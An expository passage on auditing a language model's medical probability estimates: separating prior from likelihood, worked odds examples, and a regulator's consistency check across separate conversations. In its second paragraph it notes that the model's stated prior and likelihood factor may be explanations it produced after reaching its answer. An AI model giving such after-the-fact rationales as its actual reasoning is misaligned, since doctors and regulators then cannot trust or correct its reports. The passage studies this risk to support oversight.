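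A doctor who uses a language model's probability needs a record that separates the prior from the evidence, because she can't check or replace the prior if she has only the final figure. Suppose the record shows that the model started from 5 percent, and that the patient's blood test result is eight times as likely with the disease as without it. The odds rise from 5:95 to 40:95, which gives a probability of 0.30. If 15 percent of such patients at her clinic have the disease, she can keep the factor of eight, replace the 5 percent with 15, and get 0.59. A personalist would let her use her own prior. A Keynesian would ask which prior fits everything known about this patient.

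The record should also contain the full question and every document that the model received. Even then, the 5 percent and the factor of eight may be an explanation that the model produced after reaching its final probability. A regulator could guard against this by asking for the prior, the two likelihoods and the final probability in separate conversations and checking that they fit together. In Potash's experiment, answers that clashed badly with the model's other answers were, depending on the model, 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers that fitted closely. The regulator could run this check before knowing who became ill. But a system could pass it and still have started from the wrong 5 percent. To detect this, the regulator would need the records of similar patients and would have to decide which patients count as similar.
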